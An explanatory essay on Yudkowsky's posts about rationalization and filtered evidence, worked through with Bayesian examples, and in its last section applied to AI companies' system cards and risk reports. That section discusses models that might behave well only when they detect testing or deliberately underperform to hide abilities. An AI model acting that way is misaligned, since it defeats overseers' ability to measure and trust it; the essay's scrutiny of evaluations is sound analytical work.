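# Yudkowsky's "Rationalization" and "What Evidence Filtered Evidence?": how to judge and avoid motivated argument

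## The two posts and the example of the sealed boxes

*Rationalization* and *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* are two short essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning. Both are about motivated argument, in which someone settles on a conclusion before collecting the reasons for it. *Rationalization* is about people who do this in their own thinking. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* is about a listener who hears only true statements, all chosen by someone with a stake in the matter.

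Yudkowsky published the two posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, just after a third post that introduced an example they both depend on. That post, *The Bottom Line*, came out on 28 September 2007. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* followed on 29 September and *Rationalization* on 30 September. Read the Sequences, a website that hosts his collected posts, places all three in a series of fourteen called *Against Rationalization*. Yudkowsky has since said that if he could convey only one concept about clear thinking, it would be the difference between rationality and rationalization.

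### The sealed boxes

Two sealed boxes, A and B, are up for auction, and exactly one of them holds a diamond. Signs on the outside of the boxes give some evidence about what is inside, but none is conclusive. For instance, a box with a diamond is more likely than an empty one to have a blue stamp. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and box B's owner wins the bidding. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond. Above that, the arguer then writes that box B has a blue stamp, box A is shiny, and box B is lighter than box A. These supporting lines are all true, but the arguer has left out every sign that favors box A.

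For comparison, Yudkowsky describes a curious inquirer, who lists all the signs on both boxes, works out what they imply, and only then writes at the bottom of the page an estimated 85% probability that box B contains the diamond.

The two sheets could look much alike to a buyer, but their last lines have different causes. If the blue stamp had been on box A, the inquirer would have written a different number, while the arguer would have written the same sentence and found other points to put above it. If box A's owner had bid more, the arguer would have named box A, even though the boxes were unchanged.

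Yudkowsky asks his readers to picture many copies of the world, but a long run of auctions works as well. Suppose that in a thousand auctions the arguer has written "box B" at the foot of the page, and that the diamond is in box A in 500 of them. Adding arguments to the page doesn't change where the diamonds are, so the number stays at 500 whether the arguer writes three lines or thirty.

### Odds and the likelihood ratio

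A little arithmetic makes the comparison exact. A probability measures how likely a claim is, from 0% to 100%. Odds express the same thing as a ratio of for to against, so 50% is 1:1 and 75% is 3:1. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the new odds after the observation. This is the simplest form of Bayes' theorem, the basic rule for learning from evidence.

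Yudkowsky gives no probabilities for the signs, so suppose that 60% of boxes with a diamond have a blue stamp and 20% of empty boxes do. A blue stamp on box B then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and moves the odds that the box holds a diamond from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. A second sign with a ratio of 2 would raise the odds to 6:1, about 86%, provided that the two signs don't tend to occur together regardless of what the box holds. The curious inquirer's 85% could come from a calculation like this.

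The same calculation applies to the arguer's bottom line. If the owners can't read the signs, box B's owner wins the bidding half the time whether or not box B holds the diamond, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability doesn't change. Yudkowsky allows for a weak link between the bottom line and the diamond's location. Owners with a good case may be more willing to pay for an advocate, and if the diamond's owner wins 60% of auctions, the ratio is 60/40 and the probability for box B rises to 60%. But if owners who fear that their box is empty bid higher, the same bottom line is evidence against box B. In both cases, the buyer has learned who paid and whatever can be inferred from that.

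This claim is only about the written conclusion. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, the blogger dkl9 (2023) objected that for many false claims even a clever arguer can't build a convincing case, so a convincing case should raise a listener's confidence a little. That is correct, but it concerns the lines above the conclusion. A blue stamp on box B is a fact about box B no matter who points it out. In "What Evidence Filtered Evidence?", posted the day after the boxes example, Yudkowsky uses a coin and the Monty Hall game-show puzzle to examine how much such selected facts are worth.

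Yudkowsky meant people to apply the example mainly to their own reasoning. Suppose a car makes a metallic squeal when it brakes, and its owner, who doesn't want to pay for repairs, looks for reasons why the brakes might not need them. The rule that actually produced the decision is "Never repair anything expensive." How many such drivers survive depends on how good that rule is, not on the reasons they think of afterwards. When a reader asked how to tell whether an author had written the conclusion first, Yudkowsky replied that his main point was about "the evidence we should derive from our own conclusions". A car owner who notices the thought "the brakes are probably fine" should ask what that thought is evidence of, which in this case is a dislike of repair bills.

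### Forward and backward reasoning

In *Rationalization*, Yudkowsky restates the contrast as a forward and a backward procedure. The forward procedure weighs the evidence and then reaches a probable conclusion, while the backward procedure starts from a conclusion and selects evidence that appears to favor it.

Both procedures take effort, and both answer a question. The inquirer doesn't know until the end what number will go on the bottom line, whereas the arguer knows the bottom line from the start and has to work out which arguments to write above it. After an hour of hard thought, the arguer has learned what will help sell box B, but not where the diamond is. Rationalizing may feel so much like thinking because the arguer does learn something.

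Yudkowsky writes that calling the backward procedure "rationalization" is like calling lying "truthization", and he would prefer "anti-rationality". He objects because a fixed claim is already true or false, so arguing for it can make more people believe it but can't make it truer. A person's beliefs can become more accurate only if some of them change, and the backward procedure works to keep them from changing.

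Academic philosophers use "rationalization" in nearly the same way. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, apply the word when something with little bearing on the truth, such as self-interest, makes a person favor a conclusion and then biases both the search for justifications and the assessment of them. Their rationalizer can favor a conclusion without being committed to it, whereas Yudkowsky's arguer has fixed the conclusion before looking for arguments. This makes his example clear, but more extreme than most real cases.

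There is a test for backward reasoning in probability theory. Call the probability before looking at the evidence the prior, and the probability afterwards the posterior. The rule is that the prior must equal the posterior one expects on average. Yudkowsky had derived it some weeks earlier in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). For a claim H and a possible observation E, it reads:

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

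Here P(H|E) means the probability of H once E has turned up. The blue stamp shows how the rule works. Before anyone looks, the probability that box B holds the diamond is 50%, and the chance of finding a stamp on it is 40%, the average of 60% and 20%. A stamp would raise the probability of a diamond to 75%. A missing stamp has a likelihood ratio of 40/80, or one half, and would lower it to 33.3%. The buyer may well end up more confident in box B, but the average of the two results, weighted by the chance of each, is still 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 33.3% = 30% + 20% = 50%.

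As an example of people breaking the rule, Yudkowsky gives the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. The judges took a bad life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, since witches were supposed to take care to appear virtuous. But if a good life is evidence of witchcraft, a bad life has to be evidence against it. Judges who could expect to become more certain of guilt whatever they learned had no use for the evidence. Yudkowsky writes in *Rationalization* that "If you know your destination, you are already there," and the same applies to anyone who starts thinking about a question already knowing what they will conclude.

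### Scientists and their pet hypotheses

Science seems to depend on this kind of attachment. A researcher who falls in love with an idea and sets out to prove it sometimes makes a discovery that a more detached person would have missed. Yudkowsky concedes that such pride is the engine that drives science forward. He adds that it is easier to find two people biased in opposite directions than one person with no bias.

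Later work gives the concession more support than he did. *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2026) simulates groups of agents who must find out which of two options succeeds more often. Each agent tries the option it currently rates higher and shares the results with others. Groups whose members have a moderate bias against unwelcome data learn more slowly, but they spend longer trying both options and tend to settle on the better one. Unbiased groups are more likely to drop a good option after a run of bad luck. But in the fuller version of the model, a stronger bias leads agents to completely ignore the option they don't favor, and the group splits into camps and learns less. The philosopher Uwe Peters similarly argues that values which push inquiry toward predetermined conclusions can make science more reliable as a group effort, even where they harm the individual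 scientist's thinking.

Peters's distinction is the right one, and I think most readers of Peters and Yudkowsky would agree. Yudkowsky's advice still holds if we accept it. The group does well because its members favor different hypotheses and all see the data. The car owner with the squealing brakes has no such colleagues, and even a laboratory group sees only the data from the experiments somebody chose to run.

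Yudkowsky asks the scientist to choose experiments that could push her own belief in a direction she doesn't know beforehand. Suppose she is 90% confident in her hypothesis, and an experiment would succeed 95% of the time if she is right and 50% of the time if she is wrong. A success, which has a probability of about 90%, would raise her confidence to about 94%, and a failure would cut it to about 47%. Suppose another experiment would succeed 95% of the time whether she is right or wrong. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so a success wouldn't change anyone's confidence in the hypothesis. A scientist out to prove her hypothesis has a motive to run the second experiment because it is more likely to give her a result to show, but a curious one has no reason to run it.

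### Looking for reasons behind an intuition

Some readers doubted that anyone can reason without a conclusion already in mind. The LessWrong user gRR wrote in *Against the Bottom Line* that a conclusion arrives by intuition, through a process we can't inspect. The thinker then looks for a chain of reasoning to support it, checks the chain, and repairs or discards whatever is defective. On this account, the search for support is fairly harmless. The harmful bias occurs during the checking, when people stop too early or look for a better argument only for the side they like.

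Another commenter answered that a conclusion that the thinker explores and sometimes rejects "wasn't really a bottom line", because the procedure that produces the final answer was still running. gRR accepted this, and it seems right. In a good example from the same discussion, one commenter facing an important decision picked an option more or less at random and spent hours imagining how to defend it to family and colleagues. This was exhausting, and the commenter switched when the other option turned out to be easier to defend.

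Searching for reasons is a legitimate check on an intuition only if failing to find them would lower confidence in it. Suppose someone is 70% confident in a hunch and looks for a solid argument for it. They have an 80% chance of finding one if the hunch is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong. Finding the argument should raise their confidence to about 82%, and failing to find it should lower it to about 44%. Someone who raises their confidence after a success but ignores a failure and searches again has fixed the conclusion in advance. So has someone who could find a plausible argument for anything, because the likelihood ratio of their finding one is 1.

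Most conclusions are neither fixed before the reasoning starts nor completely open. A commenter on *The Bottom Line* described a conclusion "pencilled in" at 65 where unbiased reasoning would have given 45. The arguments shift it to 55, which is closer but still wrong. The commenter added that repeated rounds can gradually remove the error, sometimes over many years. This depends on someone continuing to check after the answer has become comfortable.

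The most ambitious defense of backward reasoning comes from psychology. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, considers people who act first and then adopt the beliefs that would have made the action sensible. For example, an infant pulls back from a high edge by instinct, without any belief about heights. If the infant then concludes that heights are dangerous, it has reasoned backward, but its belief is true because the instinct evolved in response to a real danger. Cushman holds that habits and social norms carry useful information in the same way.

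Two published replies dispute how far this applies. *Rationalization in the pejorative sense* (2020) objects that Cushman's case isn't the typical form of rationalization and that his account obscures the harm rationalization does. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) grants that rationalizing may give people access to intuitions they can't reach otherwise, but finds no good reason to think it is mostly right on average. Cushman himself cites research in which people thought a lottery ticket more likely to win as soon as they had bought it. Real falls shaped the infant's instinct, but buying a ticket has no connection with the draw, so a belief based on the purchase is no better evidence about the draw than the clever arguer's last line is about the boxes.

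## Working out what selected evidence is worth

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* Yudkowsky makes the buyer's position harder by having the buyer learn about the boxes only from the clever arguer. If the boxes have enough signs to choose from, the arguer can lead a buyer who takes every true statement at face value to believe whatever the arguer likes. But ignoring the arguer would mean throwing away true facts about the boxes.

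Yudkowsky's answer is that the buyer should count as evidence both the fact and the speaker's choice to state it. A speaker's reporting rule is the procedure they use to decide which facts to pass on. The listener should first list the rules the speaker might be following. For each rule, the listener then works out how probable this exact report would be if the claim were true and if it were false, and updates on the ratio.

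### Monty Hall

A contestant on a game show picks door 1 out of three. One door hides $100,000 and the other two hide nothing. The host opens door 2, which is empty, and offers a switch to door 3. The chance that the money is behind door 3 depends on the host's rule for choosing which door to open. Many people think doors 1 and 3 are now equally likely to hide the money, because door 2 would be empty in either case, but this holds only under some rules. Yudkowsky considers three possible rules.

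Suppose the contestant picks door 1, and the host always opens an empty door from the other two, choosing at random if both are empty. If the money is behind door 1, the host opens door 2 half the time. If it is behind door 3, the host has to open door 2. When the host opens door 2, the odds of door 1 to door 3 are therefore 1:2, and the contestant should switch, with a two-thirds chance of winning. Now suppose the host always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, and it turns out to be empty. This is equally likely whether the money is behind door 1 or door 3, so each has a 50% chance. Finally, suppose the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money. The contestant should then certainly stay with door 1.

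Contestants don't always know the host's rule. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post defended people who refuse to switch, asking why a host would offer unless the host stood to gain. The procedure can account for this doubt by averaging over the possible hosts. Suppose a contestant thinks the first and third hosts are equally likely, and assume the third also picks at random between the two other doors. If the money is behind door 1, either host opens door 2 with probability 1/2. If it is behind door 3, the first host always opens door 2 and the third never does, so the average is also 1/2. The contestant therefore has no reason to prefer either door, and should stay if the third host seems even slightly more likely than the first.

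### The coin

Yudkowsky's other example is a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. Yudkowsky writes that the probability of a heads bias "could be almost anything", depending on how the speaker chose those flips. Davis (2019) worked out the first two cases below in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, a follow-up to the post.

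| Reporting rule | Probability of this report if the coin favors heads | Probability if it favors tails | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a heads bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report flips 4, 6 and 9, whatever they show | (2/3)³ = 8/27 | (1/3)³ = 1/27 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Name every head | (2/3)³ × (1/3)⁷ = 8/59,049 | (1/3)³ × (2/3)⁷ = 128/59,049 | 1/16 | 0.06 |
| Name three heads picked at random, if there are at least three | 0.997/120 | 0.701/120 | 1.42 | 0.59 |

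Under the first rule, the listener can treat the three flips as if they had watched them. Under the second, the speaker's silence about the other seven flips means that they all came up tails, and seven tails outweigh three heads. Under the third, each of the 120 ways to choose three flips out of ten is equally likely to be the one the speaker names, so the probability of this exact report is the chance of getting at least three heads, divided by 120. A heads-biased coin gives at least three heads 99.7% of the time and a tails-biased coin 70.1% of the time.

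The speaker in the third row, like a hired arguer, wants to name three heads whichever way the coin is biased. The report is still weak evidence of a heads bias, because a tails-biased coin produces fewer than three heads about 30% of the time. Such evidence is stronger when the case would be harder to make if the claim were false. If a speaker names seven heads whenever there are at least seven, the likelihood ratio is about 28, because a tails-biased coin almost never produces that many. If the speaker needs only three heads out of a hundred flips, the ratio is almost exactly 1.

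Usually the listener doesn't know the rule. Suppose they consider "three random flips, reported whatever they show" and "every head" equally likely. Under the first rule, the report has a probability of 1/120 × 8/27 = 0.00247 if the coin favors heads and 1/120 × 1/27 = 0.00031 if it favors tails. Under the second, the probabilities are 0.00014 and 0.00217. Averaging over the two rules gives 0.00130 for a heads bias and 0.00124 for a tails bias, so the report only moves the listener's probability of a heads bias from 0.5 to about 0.51.

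The listener would learn much more if the speaker had announced beforehand that they would report flips 4, 6 and 9. Even if the listener half suspects that the speaker will ignore the announcement and name every head, a report of exactly those three flips raises the listener's probability to 0.88. A speaker who was naming every head would give that report only if no other flip had come up heads, which would be a remarkable coincidence, so the report removes most of the suspicion.

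Real speakers could be following any number of rules, and Abram Demski's *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020) argues that exact updating can then be impossible for any computer. Demski assumes a listener who gives some probability to the speaker listing any set of statements that a program could list. The listener also trusts the speaker never to say anything false, and never gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to more than 1. Such a listener could come to believe the speaker is probably listing every provable statement of arithmetic. They would then have to give each provable statement a probability above 50%, including those the speaker hasn't reached yet. A program that computed these beliefs could separate the provable statements from the disprovable ones, which logicians have shown that no program can do. Demski concedes that the ordinary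 method remains compelling in practice. His theorem doesn't affect a listener with ten flips and a short list of rules, but it means that nobody can consider every possible speaker.

### When the arguer stops talking

An arguer makes points one at a time, unlike the coin report, which arrives all at once. In the comments on the post, Tom Breton proposed that a listener should start with low confidence in whatever a clever arguer is about to defend, and let each point raise it. Yudkowsky replied that the listener should start at 50% and become steadily more confident as the arguer talks. Confidence should then drop sharply when the arguer says "Therefore...", because the listener now knows no more points are coming.

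To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that there are three possible signs, that each appears independently on 60% of boxes with a diamond and 20% of empty ones, and that the arguer will mention every sign box B has. After the first sign, the buyer knows only that box B has at least one. That is true of 93.6% of boxes with a diamond and 48.8% of empty ones, so the buyer's confidence rises from 50% to 66%. A second sign would raise it to 86%. But if the arguer stops after the first, the buyer knows that box B has exactly one sign, which is true of 28.8% of boxes with a diamond and 38.4% of empty ones. The buyer's confidence should then fall to 43%, lower than before the arguer spoke, even though the one sign mentioned was real and favored box B.

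Another commenter, g, tested Breton's proposal by imagining that lightning kills the arguer just after they announce which box they favor. The listener should still give that box a probability of about 50%, but Breton's proposal would start them lower. In the example with three signs, lightning after the first sign would leave the buyer at 66%, because the buyer would learn nothing about how many signs were left. g added that most people present their best arguments first, so a weak first argument is already evidence against their side. Yudkowsky agreed with g.

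All this assumes that the arguer is trying to make a good case. A commenter pointed out that someone secretly paid by box B's owner might deliberately argue badly for box A. A listener can treat a weak argument as evidence against its conclusion only if they have some independent idea of who is paying the arguer.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to evolution when he writes that nobody can really trust natural selection until they have listened to creationists for five minutes. One reader objected that a theory should be judged by its predictions, and that bad opponents don't prove it. Most of the evidence for evolution does come from other sources. But creationists have had a long time and a strong motive to find good arguments, so the weakness of the ones they lead with is some evidence for evolution too.

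### What silence reveals

Economists had reached a more drastic conclusion about omissions a quarter of a century earlier. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxes of apples who can't lie about how many are inside. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, they should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and states the true number.

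Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has many pieces of data and can hide any of them but can't falsify them. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavorable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

The process that leads there is called unraveling. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only those above 3.8 reveal their grades. The silent students then average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would benefit from revealing theirs. Once they do, the silent average falls to 2.45, and students above that would benefit too. This continues until only the student with the lowest grades has nothing to gain by revealing them.

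Unraveling needs strong assumptions, which Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter list in *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology*. Both sides must interpret the information in the same way, the buyers must know that the seller has it, and the seller must be able to pass it on credibly and at no cost. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers nonetheless withhold information whose release wouldn't hurt the business. One of his answers is that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who doesn't have the information.

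Suppose that a fifth of Smith's students have no transcript and can't prove it. By the formula in Smith's lecture, students with grades below about 2.62 then benefit from staying silent, because the silent group as a whole averages 2.62. Silence still suggests a below-average grade, since the average for all students is 3.0, but it no longer implies the lowest possible grade. If half the students had no transcript, the cutoff would rise to about 2.83. Similarly, when an AI company's report on its model omits a test, the reader has to consider how likely it is that the company ran the test.

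Full disclosure also fails when the buyer can take in only a few facts, because, as Milgrom shows, the salesman can then report only the most favorable ones. The buyer should assume that none of the omitted facts is more favorable than the weakest one reported. For example, if a brochure lists five selling points and the weakest is that the car has cup holders, the buyer should assume that any sixth selling point would be no better than cup holders.

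Smith notes that managers frequently publish bad news, more often than the standard models can explain, and suggests that they may fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candor. A listener who assumed the worst about every omission would be unfair to many speakers.

### Opposed advocates

If one advocate leaves out half of the evidence, an advocate for the other side might supply it. Yudkowsky notes that most legal systems rely on this. He thinks two clever arguers, one for each box, are almost as good as one curious inquirer, because every sign favors one box or the other, so one of the arguers always has a motive to mention it.

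An opponent can also lead people to make better choices in the first place. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Disclosure and Choice*, consider someone who picks a project and is then judged on how well observers think it went. One project is sure to yield 4, and another yields 0 or 6 with equal chance. Someone who can sometimes prove the result, and can hide a failure, is tempted by the second project even though it averages only 3. Observers expect this, so choosing that project leaves the person worse off. If a rival who wants to make the person look bad has equal access to the evidence, the temptation disappears and the person picks the better project. If the rival has better access, the person becomes too cautious.

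This works less well when a question has more than two sides. Suppose there are five boxes, and only the owners of A and B have hired advocates. A sign that the diamond is in box D hurts both cases, so neither advocate will mention it, and a buyer may never learn of it even after a long and thorough debate. Yudkowsky warns that real problems often have many sides and non-obvious answers, which two shouting factions are unlikely to find.

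### "That argument was filtered"

Anyone who learns about filtering can use it as an excuse to dismiss nearly any argument, because nearly every argument comes from someone who selected it. Yudkowsky calls this kind of objection a Fully General Counterargument, meaning one that works equally well against true and false claims.

Yudkowsky replies that a listener who is annoyed by an opposing argument usually knows the subject already, including the best arguments on their own side. The listener has already counted the arguments the opponent left out, and has no reason to imagine further favorable facts that nobody has mentioned. They still have to count the uncomfortable fact, since "a blue stamp on box B is still evidence." Likewise, someone who has seen all ten coin flips doesn't need to care which three the speaker mentioned. The speaker's selection matters most to someone hearing about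 a subject for the first time, and from one side only.

The coin example also shows why the excuse is too vague to settle what a report is worth. A speaker who mentions only heads is filtering, but the probability of a heads bias was 0.06, 0.59 or 0.97, depending on the exact rule and the number of heads. To reject a report as worthless, the listener has to describe a plausible rule under which the speaker would have been just as likely to make the report if the claim were false.

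### When a whole community filters the same way

The listener's hardest task is usually to find out what rule the speaker uses to choose which evidence to report. The economist Robin Hanson made this point in the first comment on the post, asking what filters doctors, lawyers, parents and teachers typically apply. A mistake about the rule can lead to a large error. As Davis points out, a listener who thinks the speaker is reporting three flips chosen in advance, whatever they show, when the speaker is actually reporting every head, will put the probability that the coin favors heads at 0.89 when it should be 0.06. With enough flips, a speaker could even "prove" that a coin favors tails when it lands heads 99% of the time, since ten thousand flips would still give about 100 tails to report.

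When one person reports selectively, comparing their reports with everyone else's may expose it. Davis worries more about communities where everyone is under the same pressure. He imagines a society divided into Blues and Greens, where a third of all facts seem to support the Blues, a third seem to support the Greens, and a third are neutral. In a Green city, people can report what they like, but anyone who mentions more than one blue fact for every three green ones risks losing friends and promotions.

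Suppose nine facts bear on some decision, three of each color. Davis measures the quality of the decision by the entropy of the public discussion, a quantity that is highest when every fact gets equal attention:

- If all nine facts get equal attention, the quality is log₂ 9, or about 3.17.
- Green partisans, who block all the blue facts, leave six facts in circulation, for a quality of log₂ 6, or about 2.58.
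- People who want to be accurate but obey the 3:1 limit each report three green facts, three gray ones and one blue one. They don't all pick the same blue fact, so all three come up, but each gets a third as many mentions as the others. Six facts then have a 1/7 share of the discussion and three have a 1/21 share, which gives 6/7 × log₂ 7 + 1/7 × log₂ 21, or about 3.03.

By this measure the cautious truth-tellers lose only about 4% of the ideal, while the partisans lose 18%. Davis asks readers to be skeptical of his made-up assumptions, and adds that choosing them to make filtering look bad would be the fault he is criticizing. If anything, I expect the model to understate the harm, because it measures how much attention each fact gets and not what people conclude from the total. A newcomer who believes the community reports impartially will hear three times as much for the Greens as for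 the Blues, and may think the evidence favors the Greens when it is evenly balanced.

Davis proposes that people state their filter wherever they can do so without being punished. "Blatant cherry-picking is the best kind," he writes, because a listener who knows the rule can correct for it. The newcomer, for example, could give each mention of a blue fact three times the weight. In the coin example, the listener also needs to know the number of flips. If the listener knows that the speaker flipped the coin ten times, "I'm only telling you about the heads" is enough. Otherwise, three reported heads might have come from three flips or a thousand.

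## Reading an AI company's report on its own model

When an AI company releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes what the model can do and how it performed on safety tests. Some companies also publish risk reports, which are longer written arguments about how dangerous their models are. The company has a stake in the answer, since a finding of serious danger could delay a release or force it to add expensive safeguards. It also picks most of the tests and decides which results to publish. An outside reader is therefore much like the buyer who hears about the boxes only from the clever arguer, even if every sentence is true.

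The fact that the company wrote the report is no reason to dismiss it. That objection is a Fully General Counterargument, since it would apply equally to an accurate report. The reader has to work out how much this particular report should change their beliefs. The critics and reviewers discussed below reason much as Yudkowsky did, but they don't say they are applying his posts.

### Imagine that the conclusion is false

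A reader can suppose that the model is dangerous and that nobody at the company has noticed, then ask what the report would look like. One critic did this with Anthropic's 120-page system card for Claude 4, published in May 2025. The critic suspected that a company that wrongly trusted a deceptive model might publish much the same document.

As the critic understood the process, Anthropic ran the same tests on successive versions of the model during training, used the results to steer the training, and stopped once enough tests came out well. Any model that comes out of such a process will pass, so a pass is weak evidence of safety. A model would pass even if it behaved well only when it could tell it was being tested, or had learned to behave well only in the tested situations.

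Some of the card's authors replied that they had kept changing their methods for provoking bad behavior, and that they hadn't pushed the model very hard toward passing. One argued that a deceptive model would very likely have slipped up at some stage of training, and that the team had tested early versions. That is the right kind of answer, because it gives a reason to expect that a dangerous model would have led to a different report. Another author pointed out that Anthropic had based its judgment that the model was safe to release on evidence that it was too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it tried, not on these behavioral tests. The same author wished the team had looked harder at whether the model could deliberately underperform, which matters because a model that hid its abilities would also look weak.

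Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous.

| What the reader learns | Probability if the model is safe | Probability if it is dangerous | Probability of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's report is clean | 0.9 | 0.6 | 6.9% |
| The model passes an outside test | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.4% |
| Both of these | 0.81 | 0.12 | 1.6% |
| The company's report is alarming | 0.1 | 0.4 | 31% |

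The clean report lowers the probability only to 6.9% because a dangerous model would usually get one too. Another hundred pages of tests that a dangerous model would also pass wouldn't lower it further. Passing the outside test lowers it more, even without the report, because that test catches four out of five dangerous models. The 1.6% in the third row assumes that the two results are independent for any given kind of model. A dangerous model that recognizes tests of every kind might well pass both, and then the second pass would add little evidence to the first.

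### Find the reporting rule

The next question is how the company decided what to test and what to print. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported their tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. He found that the companies usually don't explain why their results indicate safety, or what results would have changed their minds. For example, OpenAI reported four biology tests of its o3 model. It described the first as close to saturation, meaning that the test was becoming too easy to be informative, and o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of its threshold for high risk but hadn't crossed it, and didn't explain what score would have put them across.

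A threshold is most useful if the company sets it before seeing the score. When Anthropic reported on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it wrote that one set of biology tests was saturated and could no longer rule out danger. In the Claude 4 card, it reported that the new models were below the threshold on those tests and didn't mention its earlier judgment. Stein-Perlman allows that some unexplained choices of this sort may be justified. But if a company decides whether a test counts after seeing the score, it can reach the same conclusion with almost any score.

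The score also depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show everything it can do. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating the result to give the model several attempts. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests hadn't shown that. Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked these examples because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. They show that a reported score can be much too low, but not how often this happens.

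*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a checklist of what outsiders need to know about a chemical or biological test. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully. No report came close to that combined total on any one test. The best result on a single test was 5 of the 19 criteria that applied for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4.

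None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. The companies gave no sample questions from the tests, no full account of their elicitation, and no concrete statement of what evidence would have overturned their conclusions. The last omission matters most to a reader applying the previous step, because without such a statement it is hard to tell whether the company could have reached any other conclusion.

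Two cases from the same comparison show how a true number can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format may have hidden progress. SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation when OpenAI reported the scores, so OpenAI can't have been avoiding it. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, the model outscored experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of the tests.

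Unlike the buyers in Milgrom's disclosure model, readers shouldn't assume the worst about every gap. A company may hold back test questions because they could help an attacker, or because a future model might train on them. Neither reason explains leaving out a human score already published in the paper introducing the test. Reed and colleagues recognize that companies may want to weigh all the evidence together instead of binding themselves to fixed thresholds. They suggest that companies publish an indicative list of worrying results in advance, which they could still revise. Their study covers only one area of risk and three reports, chosen partly for their detail. Their impression is that reporting has become more detailed over time.

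### Separate the conclusion from the case made for it

A company can reach the right conclusion about its own model through a bad argument. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report with a section on automated research and development, which concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research in any field. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, accepts this conclusion in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), but would "likely disagree" with it if it had only the report's original evidence.

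Most of Anthropic's tests of independent work had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer was "Unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%. Even if all 16 chose "Unlikely", the risk could still be large. METR suggests adding an option such as "below 1%".

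Five of the 16 didn't choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, then wrote in the risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never answered the question directly. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) treats this miscount as a significant issue. METR dropped it from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text, but it recommends the original review to readers.

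Following up only on the worrying answers filters the evidence. As an invented example, suppose that eight of the 16 really believed the model met the threshold, and that a quarter of each group misread the question and gave the wrong answer. Six believers and two others would give the worrying answer, so the total would still be correct. If the company then talks only to those eight, it will correct the two who gave the worrying answer by mistake but miss the two believers who gave the reassuring one, and the total will fall to six. This can happen without anyone lying or applying pressure. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed its employees hard, though it received only summaries of the conversations.

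The survey's wording leaned the same way. Staff read at the start that Anthropic would use the survey to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the table containing the crucial question was about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted, because of its earlier experiments with software developers, that people can judge how much AI affects their work. Even a perfect survey would not have settled the argument, because progress could still speed up dangerously without full automation if AI ran all the experiments while people chose the research direction.

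METR accepted the report's conclusion because of outside evidence. It had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and the public had been using the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. If the model could have done this, many users would have had good reason to try, and somebody would probably have noticed. The survey might easily have come out the same way for a more capable model, but months of public use without such a report would have been much less likely. This kind of evidence is available only after release, when a dangerous model could already have done harm.

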